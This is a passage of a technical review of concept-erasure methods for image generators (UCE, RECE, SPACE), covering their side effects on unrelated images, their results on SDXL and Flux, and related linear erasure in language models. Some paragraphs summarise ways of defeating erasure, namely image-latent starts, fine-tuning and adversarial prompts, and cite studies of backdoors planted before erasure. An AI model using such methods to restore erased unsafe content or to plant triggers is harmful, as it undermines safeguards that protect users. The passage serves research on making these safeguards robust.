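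### Attacks that don't depend on the text

UCE and RECE change only how text reaches the image model, so an attacker who supplies the concept some other way can avoid the edit. Weng and colleagues tested this by starting generation from a latent computed from a picture of the erased object, with an empty prompt. The object appeared in about 95 percent of images from the UCE-edited model, whether they computed the latent with that model or the unedited one.

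The attacker already has a picture of the object and the model largely reconstructs it, which makes this result less worrying. It matters more for services that let users upload and edit pictures. Weng and colleagues did not test RECE, but RECE edits the same matrices as UCE, so it would probably fail in much the same way.

An attacker who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model to bring back a removed concept. Liu and Zhang briefly fine-tuned UCE-edited models to restore each of the ten Imagenette classes. The classifier's average accuracy rose from 11.2 percent to 48.8 percent with one method and 58.3 percent with another, compared with 74.9 percent for the unedited model. With the more successful method, accuracy rose from zero to 98.5 percent for chain saws but fell from 68.5 to 15.0 percent for golf balls.

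Liu and Zhang didn't test RECE either. RECE's extra rounds of erasure leave the rest of the U-Net unchanged, so fine-tuning would probably restore the erased concepts too.

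## What do the accumulated edits do to unrelated images?

RECE leaves most of the U-Net unchanged, but every prompt passes through the matrices it edits, including prompts unrelated to the erased concept. The damage is small on everyday captions but can be severe for particular concepts, especially those that resemble the erased one, and most of that severe damage doesn't show up in average scores.

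### How the edits reach unrelated prompts

Since the UCE edit shifts every embedding $x$ by $(u\cdot x)(c^*-c)$, it changes the output of a key or value matrix by

$$(u\cdot x)\,W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

An edit leaves an embedding's output unchanged only if the embedding is orthogonal to $u$. Any other embedding's output shifts by the embedding's overlap with $u$ times the difference between the pre-edit outputs for the destination and the erased concept. Redirecting a concept to something similar therefore does less damage to other concepts than redirecting it to something very different.

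RECE adds one such term per round. Let $e_1=c$ be the embedding erased by the UCE edit, let $e_2,e_3,\dots$ be the derived embeddings erased in the following rounds, and let $u_k$ be the vector that triggers edit $k$. After $n$ edits, the total change for a single erased concept is

$$W_nx-W^{\text{old}}x=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_k\cdot x)\,W_{k-1}(c^*-e_k),\qquad W_0=W^{\text{old}}.$$

A prompt that barely overlaps with $u_1$ can still overlap with $u_2$ or $u_3$. The later edits can also change the output for the destination, as they did in the two-dimensional example.

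Such damage can spread to every image when the destination is the empty prompt, because classifier-free guidance uses that prompt at every step. With guidance scale $s$, the sampler combines the two noise predictions as

$$s\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-(s-1)\,\epsilon_{\text{empty}}.$$

At the usual scale of 7.5, guidance multiplies any error in the empty-prompt prediction by 6.5. Most of this error cancels if the prediction for the user's prompt has the same error, but the two errors may differ. Nobody seems to have measured how much of RECE's damage to unrelated images comes from errors in the empty-prompt prediction.

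The preserve list only partly limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues tested whether UCE's side effects came only from its reliance on a concept's last token. Better token handling helped, but UCE still disturbed other concepts much more than their double-projection method did.

### Scores on everyday captions

Gong and colleagues erased nudity from a model, generated images from 30,000 COCO captions, and compared them with the unedited model's images. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports a similar test with 5,000 captions and three different erased concepts. Its FID values are much higher because it uses different reference images.

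| Concept erased | Source | Score | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Gong and colleagues | FID (lower is better) | none | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| | | CLIP score (higher is better) | 31.33 | 31.26 | 30.95 |
| Nudity | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | FID | 14.23 | 14.55 | 14.91 |
| | | CLIP score | 31.36 | 31.18 | 30.91 |
| Van Gogh's style | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | FID | 14.23 | 14.56 | 14.32 |
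| | | CLIP score | 31.36 | 31.22 | 31.35 |
| Garbage truck | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | FID | 14.23 | 14.58 | 14.88 |
| | | CLIP score | 31.36 | 31.27 | 31.02 |

In both sources, erasing nudity with RECE lowers the CLIP score by about 0.4 points, and UCE lowers it by less. These losses are small compared with those of some fine-tuning methods. In Gong and colleagues' test, Concept Ablation had an FID of 7.87 and Selective Amnesia 17.34. Concept Ablation's images differed more from the original model's than RECE's did, but they still matched their captions, with a higher CLIP score than RECE's.

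FID can stay low even when individual pictures change, but LPIPS would detect those changes. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* measured the LPIPS distance between the pictures that the edited and unedited models made from the same captions and seeds. The distance was 0.13 after UCE erased nudity and 0.16 after RECE did, so most of the change came with the first edit.

Other artists' styles also survived fairly well. When Gong and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, images in other artists' styles changed by an LPIPS distance of 0.08 with RECE and 0.05 with UCE. When they erased Kelly McKernan's style, the distances were 0.04 and 0.03. ESD changed other styles more, by 0.26 and 0.21 in the same two tests.

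In the table's Van Gogh rows, RECE scored better than UCE, which is odd because RECE starts with a UCE edit and then erases more. The gap is small, and the two runs may have used different preserve lists. Differences of a tenth of a CLIP point are too small to rank methods.

### Garbage trucks, churches and tench

Gong and colleagues also measured how well a classifier recognised the other nine Imagenette classes after they erased one. Averaged over all ten erasures, accuracy was 79.8 percent after UCE and 78.5 percent after RECE, compared with 78.2 percent for the unedited model, so RECE does not seem to harm the other classes.

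But five of the ten RECE models are simply UCE models with no extra round. The other five differ widely.

| Class erased | Search penalty $\lambda$ | Other classes, unedited | Other classes, UCE | Other classes, RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 0.001 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| Church | 0.001 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| English springer | 0.1 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Golf ball | 0.1 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
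| Parachute | 0.1 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 79.1 |

The entire drop in the average comes from erasing garbage trucks, where the extra round lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 13.3 points. With 500 images per class, that is about 600 of 4,500 images, far more than chance would produce. The extra round must have damaged at least two of the nine classes, because even a fall from perfect accuracy to zero in one class would lower their average by only 11.1 points.

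Erasing churches used the same weak penalty and single round as erasing garbage trucks but did not damage unrelated images, so the penalty setting alone does not predict the damage. The formula above suggests that the derived embedding for garbage trucks overlaps more with other classes than the one for churches does, but Gong and colleagues did not publish the embeddings or their overlaps.

Scores on COCO captions would hardly reveal damage around a single concept. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, the extra round of erasure for garbage trucks lowered the CLIP score by only 0.25. Few everyday captions mention anything close to a garbage truck, so such damage barely changes an average over thousands of unrelated scenes.

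The damage is occasionally broad enough to affect images generated from everyday captions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) erased six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one by one and scored each edited model on 200 COCO captions. The unedited model's CLIP score was 25.75 (on a different scale from the scores above). RECE scored between 25.3 and 26.0 for five of the concepts, but only 17.59 after erasing tench. UCE's lowest score was also for tench, at 24.31.

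A score of 17.59 means the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions. In the same test, a method that also destroyed the model's ability to draw unrelated objects scored about 14.

This was probably not the configuration that Gong and colleagues recommend, since they ran no extra rounds for tench, and without extra rounds RECE would have scored the same as UCE. Li and colleagues also timed RECE's erasure of parachutes at 34 minutes, compared with Gong and colleagues' 3.4 seconds, which suggests a different setup. Still, the result shows what can happen when someone runs the loop on a concept that doesn't need it. Li and colleagues' own method also dropped, to 19.58, when it erased parachutes.

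### A little more removal at a high price

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) provide another independent measurement in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, a study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model before someone else erases a concept from it. They also ran each erasure method on a clean model, and those baseline runs show the method's ordinary side effects.

| Concepts erased | Measure | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
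|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | Erased object recognised (%) | 93.4 | 19.0 | 10.9 |
| | Other objects recognised (%) | 92.0 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
| Celebrities | Erased person recognised (%) | 92.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Other people recognised (%) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 70.9 |

CIFAR-10 has ten common classes, such as birds and ships, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. By that baseline, RECE removed these objects almost completely. It gained eight points of removal over UCE but lost six points on the other classes.

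The celebrity result is much worse. UCE had already reduced recognition of the erased person to 0.4 percent, so RECE had almost nothing left to remove, but its extra edits lowered recognition of ten other celebrities by 20 points. *SPEED* (2025) makes the same criticism of RECE. Of the methods it compares, RECE produced the images least similar to the erased concept, and the paper argues that pushing similarity that low is unnecessary and harms other concepts. Gong and colleagues' own rule is to skip the extra rounds when UCE has already erased the concept, and following it here would have left the other celebrities nearly intact.

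### Does the search penalty trade removal for quality?

When Gong and colleagues raised the search penalty $\lambda$ while erasing nudity, the CLIP score on a subset of COCO captions tended to rise, while the LPIPS distance from the original pictures and the change in the weights tended to fall. This experiment is the evidence that $\lambda$ limits damage to unrelated images, since Theorem 1 does not prove it.

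The number of exposed body parts did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, although one would expect more nudity at higher penalties because the edit then erases an embedding that matches the removed concept less closely. Gong and colleagues concluded that preserving the model's abilities "does not always affect the erasure effect".

Part of the explanation may be noise. The finished model produced 66 detections, and if these were independent, the count would typically vary by about eight in either direction by chance. Several detections often come from one picture, which makes the count even noisier.

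Removal may also depend only weakly on $\lambda$ over part of the range. In the two-dimensional example, the UCE edit leaves 9.1 percent of the concept's output along its original direction. One further round reduces this to 4.1 percent with $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=0.01$, 4.7 percent with $\lambda=0.1$ and 8.7 percent with $\lambda=1$. Up to about $\lambda=0.1$, a shorter embedding removes almost as much of the concept as a long one, but the round removes progressively less as $\lambda$ increases further.

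For nudity, some protection of ordinary images seems to weaken erasure very little, so a developer has little reason to choose a very small $\lambda$. Comparisons between UCE and RECE still repeatedly show a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving other images, and the weak penalty that finally removed garbage trucks also did the most harm to other classes. The ablation covers only nudity, and Gong and colleagues did not repeat it for garbage trucks, where it would have been most informative.

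### Damage falls mostly on neighbours

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the most direct study of which other concepts an erasure damages, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. They erased one concept at a time and checked whether the model could still draw the others, using 500 images of each. They did not test RECE.

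Erasing "English springer" also damaged other dog breeds but left most of the remaining classes intact. Bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes were exceptions, and got worse no matter which class was erased. The unedited model drew them correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so a small disturbance was probably enough to spoil them. The damage between two classes could also be unequal, with erasing the first harming the second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

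The choice of destination also mattered. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but removed the target least effectively. An unrelated destination did about as much harm as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best destination was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as "moving van" for "garbage truck". This fits the formula above, in which a smaller gap between the concept and its destination means less damage. RECE reuses the same destination in every round, so a good choice should help each time, though Bui and colleagues matched the model's noise predictions instead of its keys and values.

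The best evidence on how RECE itself affects neighbouring concepts comes from the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, introduced in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025). It covers 79 everyday objects from COCO. Each prompt names one object, with or without one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Each edited model generates four images per prompt, for a total of 20,224.

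After "car" is erased, the 64 car prompts (the erase set) should no longer produce cars, and all other prompts (the preserve set) should still produce what they describe. The evaluation uses a CLIP-based image classifier and three visual question-answering models, and the scores here are from the classifier.

| Base model | Prompts | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Erase set (lower is better) | 92.7 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
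| | Preserve set (higher is better) | 92.2 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Erase set | 92.6 | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| | Preserve set | 92.3 | 67.3 | 58.1 |

RECE removed about seven points more than UCE but scored about nine points lower on the preserve set, the content each method should have kept. It still scored slightly higher there than the other four methods tested on version 1.4, which got between 53 and 56 percent.

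The losses are far larger than those in the other tests. UCE lost 25 points on SEE's preserve set, but lost nothing on CIFAR-10 in Braun and colleagues' test and little on COCO captions. SEE's prompts describe unusual combinations, such as a medium green rubber couch, which may be easier to disrupt than plain captions. The ranking of the two methods is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

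As in Bui and colleagues' results, accuracy on the preserve set was lowest for concepts close to the erased one. Erasing "cup" lowered the model's accuracy on "wine glass" from 91.2 percent to 47.4 percent with UCE and 45.1 percent with RECE, so almost all of this loss came from the first edit.

### Categories and attributes

The edits don't match the categories that people use. Saha and colleagues erased broad classes and then prompted for members of those classes. After RECE had erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent in the unedited model. Erasure worked best on kitchen items, but the rate still fell only from 94.5 to 62.3 percent.

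Yet erasing "blue couch" stopped every method in the researchers' example from drawing a blue chair, and erasing "green broccoli" stopped them from drawing a green handbag. In both cases the prompt that failed shares a word with the erased one. "Car" shares no word with "vehicle", so its embedding may overlap too little with that of "vehicle" to trigger the edit. If so, erasing a category by name gives developers little protection, but an erasure can still damage harmless prompts that share an adjective with the target.

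RECE also removed concepts unevenly. On average, it did better than UCE on the erase set, but for cars, couches and teddy bears, its accuracy on prompts that should have failed was 68 to 73 percent, about twice UCE's.

A subtler side effect is attribute leakage, where a description of the erased object is applied to another one. After Saha and colleagues erased benches, for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a bird made of wood and no bench. The word "wooden" still reaches the U-Net, and the attention for that word shifts to the remaining object.

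The unedited model gives the second object the wrong attribute 35.0 percent of the time. The rate rose to 52.1 percent after UCE and 57.3 percent after RECE. It was higher still after the other four methods, at 58.9 to 61.1 percent.

Leakage also depended on the type of attribute. For sizes, it rose from 55.3 percent in the unedited model to 76.0 percent after RECE, and for materials from 30.2 to 50.2 percent. For colours, RECE leaked less than UCE, at 45.5 percent against 50.1. FID would miss most of this leakage, because an image of a wooden bird can still be of good quality.

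### One at a time or all at once

Since variants such as "large couch" survive the erasure of "couch", Saha and colleagues also tried erasing the variants. They compared erasing a list of concepts in a single run with erasing the same concepts one after another, each time starting from the model that the previous erasure had produced.

With every method, erasing the variants one by one removed the target much more effectively than erasing them all at once. After all-at-once erasure, models still drew couches and teddy bears, even though all 63 variants were on the list. After one-by-one erasure, no model drew a teddy bear, though those edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch.

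The UCE formula suggests why. Suppose that $k$ variants all had the same embedding, of length 1, and that the destination were the zero vector. The share of the concept's output that survives would be

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{k+\lambda_2}\ \text{ in one joint edit},\qquad \left(\frac{\lambda_2}{1+\lambda_2}\right)^{k}\ \text{ in } k \text{ successive edits}.$$

With $\lambda_2=0.1$ and three variants, that is 3.2 percent for the joint edit and 0.08 percent for the sequence. The joint edit has a single penalty on distance from the original weights. In a sequence, each edit penalizes only distance from the latest weights, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model. RECE's rounds work the same way, which helps explain their stronger removal and their side effects.

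The advantage depends on how alike the variants are. If the two embeddings are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$, a joint edit leaves the output for the first at 13 percent of its original length. Erasing the first and then the second leaves it at 37 percent, because the later edit partly undoes the earlier one. The variants of a couch all end in the same word, so their embeddings may be close enough for a sequence of edits to do better than a joint edit.

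Saha and colleagues compared the two procedures only by how often the target appeared afterward, and did not report accuracy on other objects. A model that produced nothing but noise would score perfectly on that measure, and the collapse in Wu and colleagues' celebrity test showed that such a failure is possible. The comparison therefore shows that accumulated edits erase more, but not how they affect unrelated images.

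*To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports a contrary result from a test that erased several objects. A classifier's top guess was still right for 55.6 percent of images of the remaining classes after RECE, but for only 23.4 percent after UCE. UCE removed every target and RECE removed 97.8 percent. Extra rounds of erasure are unlikely to have more than doubled what the first edit preserved, so the two baselines probably used different preserve lists or weights.

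## Does the method work on larger and newer image models?

Gong and colleagues developed and tested RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), RECE still removes more than a single UCE edit does, but much of an erased artistic style remains. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers for RECE to edit, and no paper up to December 2026 appears to test it on either model.

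### From 19 million to 340 million parameters

SDXL keeps the U-Net and its cross-attention layers, so the formulas for the edit and the search apply unchanged. It has 70 such layers, compared with 16 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it joins the outputs of two text encoders, which lengthens each text embedding from 768 to 2,048 entries. Novello and Tonello report 340 million parameters in the key and value matrices, up from 19 million.

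They attribute the weaker results of closed-form edits on SDXL to this growth. The erasing and preserving terms in UCE constrain only a few embeddings and leave most of each matrix undetermined. The penalty on changing the weights then selects the solution closest to the original, which tends to "diffuse tiny updates across the entire matrix". They suggest that a concept can survive these small, spread-out changes in a large and redundant matrix.

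The algebra of the edit gives this argument little support. UCE multiplies all the matrices by the same factor, so it moves the erased embedding the same fraction of the way to its destination whether the model has 32 matrices or 140, however small the change to each entry. Novello and Tonello's nudity figures also give the argument little support. UCE cut the number of pictures with nudity by 41 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 39 percent on SDXL, although RECE's reduction fell from 74 to 62 percent.

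Two other differences may matter more. An edit of rank one or two covers a smaller share of SDXL's 2,048-dimensional embedding space. SDXL also feeds the U-Net a summary vector of the whole prompt that bypasses cross-attention, and neither UCE nor RECE edits that route. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an erased concept reaches the image that way.

### Adding a sparsity penalty

Novello and Tonello's remedy is a method called SPACE. It adds the absolute values of all the matrix entries to the UCE objective, here written $D(W)$:

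$$\min_W\;D(W)+\mu\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|.$$

(Novello and Tonello write $\lambda$ for $\mu$, but their $\lambda$ is unrelated to RECE's search penalty.) A penalty on absolute values sets many small entries to exactly zero, while a squared penalty only makes them smaller. They want the concept to depend on fewer parameters, each of which the edit can change by more.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no single formula gives the minimum. SPACE approaches it in up to 1,000 steps of a standard algorithm called FISTA:

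$$W^{(k)}=T\!\left(\Theta-\tfrac{1}{L}\nabla D(\Theta)\right),\qquad T(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max\!\left(|x|-\tfrac{\mu}{L},\,0\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the latest matrix plus some momentum from the previous step. Each step moves down the gradient of the UCE objective, then shrinks every entry towards zero by $\mu/L$, setting any entry with magnitude below $\mu/L$ to zero. The gradient has an exact formula, so SPACE needs no backpropagation through the image model.

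Convergence requires a step size that suits the objective. Novello and Tonello prove that the following value of $L$ is large enough:

$$L=2\left(\sigma_{\max}(C_EC_E^{\top})+\lambda_1\sigma_{\max}(C_PC_P^{\top})+\lambda_2\right),$$

where the columns of $C_E$ and $C_P$ are the erased and preserved embeddings and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The objective is convex, so the steps lead to its global minimum, and the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$. The guarantee covers the objective, not the disappearance of the concept from images. On their graphics card, 1,000 steps take under two minutes.

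Unlike RECE, SPACE solves one fixed problem, using the same lists of embeddings at every step, and never searches for a new embedding that brings the concept back. With $\mu=0$, it solves the same problem as UCE, only more slowly, and Novello and Tonello's pictures at that setting look like UCE's. The zeros appear early, and SPACE's later steps repair the preserved styles, whereas later rounds of RECE risk damaging them.

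The objective also shows where the penalty acts. At the minimum,

$$W=W_{\text{UCE}}-\frac{\mu}{2}\,S A^{-1},$$

where $A$ is the matrix from the UCE solution and $S$ holds the signs of the entries of $W$ (or a number between $-1$ and $1$ where an entry is zero). Take one erased embedding $c$, an empty preserve list and $\lambda_2=1$, the value Novello and Tonello use. Then $A^{-1}c=c/(1+\|c\|^2)$, but $A^{-1}x=x$ for any $x$ at right angles to $c$. The penalty therefore hardly changes the output for the erased embedding and mostly changes the outputs for embeddings on neither list. Even with both lists empty, it would pull every entry about 0.011 closer to zero at the setting they use for styles.

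So SPACE may erase more than UCE partly because it weakens the model's response to anything that the preserve list doesn't protect. A run with the penalty and nothing to erase would show how large this effect is, but Novello and Tonello do not report one. They found that giving UCE's erasing term more weight degraded the pictures and did not give a good balance.

### Nudity on SDXL

Novello and Tonello used the same I2P nudity prompts and detection threshold as in their Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests.

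| Model | Images with any detection | Breasts, genitals and buttocks detected | Feet, bellies and armpits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 61 | 36 | 68 |
| UCE | 37 | 18 | 36 |
| RECE | 23 | 12 | 22 |
| SPACE | 16 | 5 | 17 |

RECE removed more than UCE in every column, and SPACE removed more than RECE. The gap between RECE and SPACE is only seven images, and the comparison favours SPACE in two ways. SPACE erased "nude woman" and redirected it to "woman with clothes", while UCE kept the plain target "nudity" because the more specific phrases made UCE perform worse. Novello and Tonello also chose $\mu$ by a grid search, but they don't report the number of rounds or the search penalty they used for RECE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, where RECE's published settings fit better, RECE resisted Ring-A-Bell prompts better than SPACE did.

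SPACE is also sensitive to its setting $\mu$. Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, produced 78 images containing nudity before editing and 55 after UCE. With SPACE, it produced 51 at $\mu=0.028$, 30 at $0.03$ and 19 at $0.04$, but its images for harmless prompts differed more from the original model's as $\mu$ rose. The researchers did not run RECE on this model.

### Artistic styles on SDXL

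To erase styles, Novello and Tonello redirected each artist's name to "art", then measured how often a CLIP-based classifier recognised each style. The table shows these recognition rates, as percentages, after they erased Van Gogh and Monet together.

| Style | Unedited | UCE | RECE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100 | 82 | 70 | 68 |
| Monet (erased) | 100 | 86 | 86 | 74 |
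| Picasso | 100 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Watercolour | 100 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| Hokusai | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Warhol | 98 | 96 | 84 | 88 |

RECE removed more of Van Gogh's style than UCE did. For Monet, the two methods had the same classifier result, but RECE's images matched the prompt less closely by CLIP score (30.97 against 32.99). RECE's stronger erasure came with losses on all four of the other styles, especially Picasso's, which fell to 76 percent, against 100 for UCE and 92 for SPACE. Every percentage is even, which is consistent with 50 images per style, so the gap between RECE and SPACE on Picasso may be eight images.

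None of the three methods came close to removing a style. Even after SPACE, the classifier recognised Van Gogh in about two thirds of the images. In one round of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a different classifier recognised Van Gogh in 17.9 percent of images after RECE, so moving from that model seems to weaken RECE much more on styles than on nudity.

SPACE also does not preserve other styles better than UCE in every case. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh alone, SPACE reduced recognition of Picasso's style to 58 percent and Warhol's to 74 percent, while UCE left them at 98 and 96 percent. This is consistent with a penalty that weakens any style missing from the preserve list.

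### No fixed embedding in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 [dev], a 12-billion-parameter model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, replace the U-Net with a transformer. In its attention layers, each text or image token can draw on all the others. Flux begins with dual-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, and continues with single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Every block updates both the text and the image tokens.

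In a U-Net, each cross-attention layer multiplies the same text embedding by its own matrices. In block $\ell$ of Flux, the text keys are instead

$$k^{(\ell)}=W_k^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)},$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the text feature that the previous block produced. After the first block, it depends on the image so far and the denoising step as well as the prompt. The UCE formula needs a fixed vector to erase, and here the vector changes with every image and every step. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, give this as the reason why UCE cannot edit the inner blocks. It is a bigger problem for RECE, whose search looks for one embedding to feed into all the edited matrices at once.

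The text embeddings are still fixed at the point where they enter the transformer. UCE's published code for Flux edits two layers there, one that receives token embeddings from the T5 text encoder and one that receives CLIP's summary of the prompt. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) makes its own closed-form edit to video transformers at the same kind of entry point. Grebe and colleagues could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3, which combines T5 and CLIP embeddings before projecting them. That projection is also linear, so the obstacle looks practical rather than mathematical.

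### How UCE performs on Flux

Several studies have tested UCE on Flux.1 [dev]. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the erased concept in three studies that edited these entry layers.

| Source | Test | Unedited | UCE | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | 931 I2P nudity prompts | 20.2 | 18.7 | 6.8 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 63.9 | 55.4 | 28.8 |
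| | Plain requests for a naked person | 77 | 73 | 10 |
| | Stitch (a Disney character) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Albert Einstein | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | I2P | 44 | 30 | 23 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 93 | 56 | 43 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten ImageNet objects | 90.6 | 23.9 | 1.0 |

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, found a larger effect on nudity than Grebe and colleagues did. Their starting rates were also much higher, so the two groups probably used different prompts. Both found that UCE left most of the nudity in place. Braun and colleagues counted 245 exposed body parts after UCE on Flux and 83 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but these counts also depend on how much nudity each model draws before editing.

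UCE removes named characters and people almost completely, but it is less effective on nudity. This difference comes partly from the wording of the tests. A request for Stitch contains the exact name that the edit erased, whereas the plain nudity prompts ask for a "naked person" after an edit that erased "nudity". But even when Grebe and colleagues erased the longer phrase "nudity naked erotic sexual", UCE still left 75 of the 100 images explicit. They conclude that closed-form edits suit sharply defined targets better than broad visual ones.

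*EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes such leftovers, or "concept residue", to the missing cross-attention layers. Zhang and colleagues' object results complicate that explanation. After UCE, a classifier still recognised churches in 63 percent of the images, gas pumps in 73 percent and golf balls in 76 percent. With the researchers' double-projection edit, which also uses a formula to change the same entry layers, the figures were 12, 0 and 1 percent. Editing only these layers is therefore enough to remove most objects, and much of UCE's shortfall comes from its formula. Nobody has shown the same for nudity. On Flux, UCE reduced accuracy on the other nine classes by only 2.2 points, compared with 6.7 points in the same researchers' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

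Other researchers have turned to training. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EraseAnything*, fine-tune small added weight matrices and suppress the attention that the concept's words receive. GEM, a training method by Grebe and colleagues, erases nudity in three and a half minutes, against 12 seconds for UCE, so speed is a weaker argument for closed-form edits here than it was against the hour-long methods of 2023. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP text encoder, which nearly halves nudity on Flux without lowering the CLIP score on everyday captions.

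### What RECE would need on Flux

None of the three studies in the table tested RECE on Flux, and Braun and colleagues tested only UCE and the fine-tuning method ESD on it. Sun and colleagues included RECE in their Stable Diffusion 1.4 comparisons and added RECE-style adversarial editing to their own method on that model, but they report no such variant for Flux.

The algebra allows the method to be tried on these models. The search would run separately on each of the two entry layers because they receive different embeddings. The T5 layer maps 4,096 inputs to 3,072 outputs, so many different embeddings produce the same output, and the search formula without a penalty requires an inverse that doesn't exist. The search would therefore need the penalty, which served mainly to limit damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

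The repeated edits would also be limited to changing how text enters Flux. All the later blocks, where text and image features mix, would stay the same. Editing those blocks would require generating many images and recording text features across denoising steps, so the method would no longer finish in seconds.

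## Is repeated search better than one wider edit?

To address incomplete erasure, RECE repeatedly searches for an embedding that still produces the concept and removes it. A developer could instead describe the concept more fully at the start, with many words, prompts or generated images, and remove it all in one edit. One set of experiments, on a method called PARSE, compared the two approaches. A fuller description helped much more than repeated search, and combining them worked best.

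Several recent one-shot methods are wider in a different sense, which can confuse the comparison. They protect more of the other concepts but still describe the erased concept by a single embedding. The added protection reduces side effects, but it doesn't remove the embeddings that an attacker can use to bring the concept back.

### The same choice in language models

Researchers who study language models faced this choice earlier, when they tried to remove a property such as gender from the vectors that represent words. They wanted to prevent any linear classifier (one that decides from a weighted sum of a vector's entries) from predicting the property. Iterative nullspace projection, from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing.

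R-LACE (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022) looks for one projection of a chosen rank that leaves the best possible linear classifier as badly off as possible. It has an exact formula for some kinds of predictor and needs a numerical solver for others. LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) has a formula throughout. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' average vectors, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. LEACE replaces every vector $x$ with

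$$x-\frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

This gives the two groups the same average, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. *Unmerge* (2026) describes both methods as giving guarantees about the distribution of activations.

A two-dimensional example shows how repeated rounds can delete more than necessary. Suppose the groups' averages differ by $\delta=(1,1)$ and the two entries have variances of 1 and 4. The best linear classifier uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta=(1,0.25)$, which gives more weight to the first entry because it is less noisy. Deleting that direction only shrinks the difference between the averages from 1.41 to 0.73, so another classifier still works. A second round deletes the remaining dimension, and with it everything else that the vectors encoded. LEACE removes the whole difference in one step and keeps one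 dimension.

LEACE and the closed-form erasers each move an input along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input's overlap with a second vector. LEACE scales the second vector so that the edit maps the fixed direction to zero, which makes the edit impossible to invert. The Double Projections edit by Zhang and colleagues does the same when the destination lies within the preserved span. UCE almost always leaves part of the fixed direction, which RECE's search amplifies.

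*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, 2026) applies a closely related idea to image generation. The method computes a direction to erase in the value vectors while the model generates, and gives less weight to components that matter for a list of retained concepts.

LEACE's guarantee does not apply to image generators, because it only covers linear classifiers applied to vectors like those LEACE was fitted on. An attacker with the generator's weights can choose any embedding, and the U-Net processes it nonlinearly, through a softmax and 50 denoising steps. LEACE also needs labelled examples of vectors with and without the property, while someone erasing a concept usually starts from a few phrases.

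Nullspace projection also has a reliable stopping rule, which RECE lacks. Training a linear classifier is typically a convex problem, so a round that finds no useful classifier is good evidence that none exists. If RECE's search finds no embedding that brings the concept back, a different search still might.

Linear erasure can fail to change behaviour even in a classifier. *InstantForget* (2026) tests LEACE on a classifier with a backdoor, where a hidden trigger in the input forces a chosen label. LEACE removed the direction separating triggered from clean inputs and barely affected ordinary performance, but the classifier still gave triggered inputs the attacker's label. The erased direction represented the legitimate target class as much as the trigger.

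### Single edits that protect more

Zhang and colleagues start from a weakness in UCE's least-squares objective. When UCE erases $c$, it also disturbs any preserved embedding $p$ that overlaps with it. In the notation of the UCE solution, with $N$ as the sum of the outer products of the erased and preserved embeddings, the ratio of the two disturbances is exactly

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\,p\|}{\|\Delta W\,c\|}=\frac{|c^{\top}N^{-1}p|}{|c^{\top}N^{-1}c|}.$$

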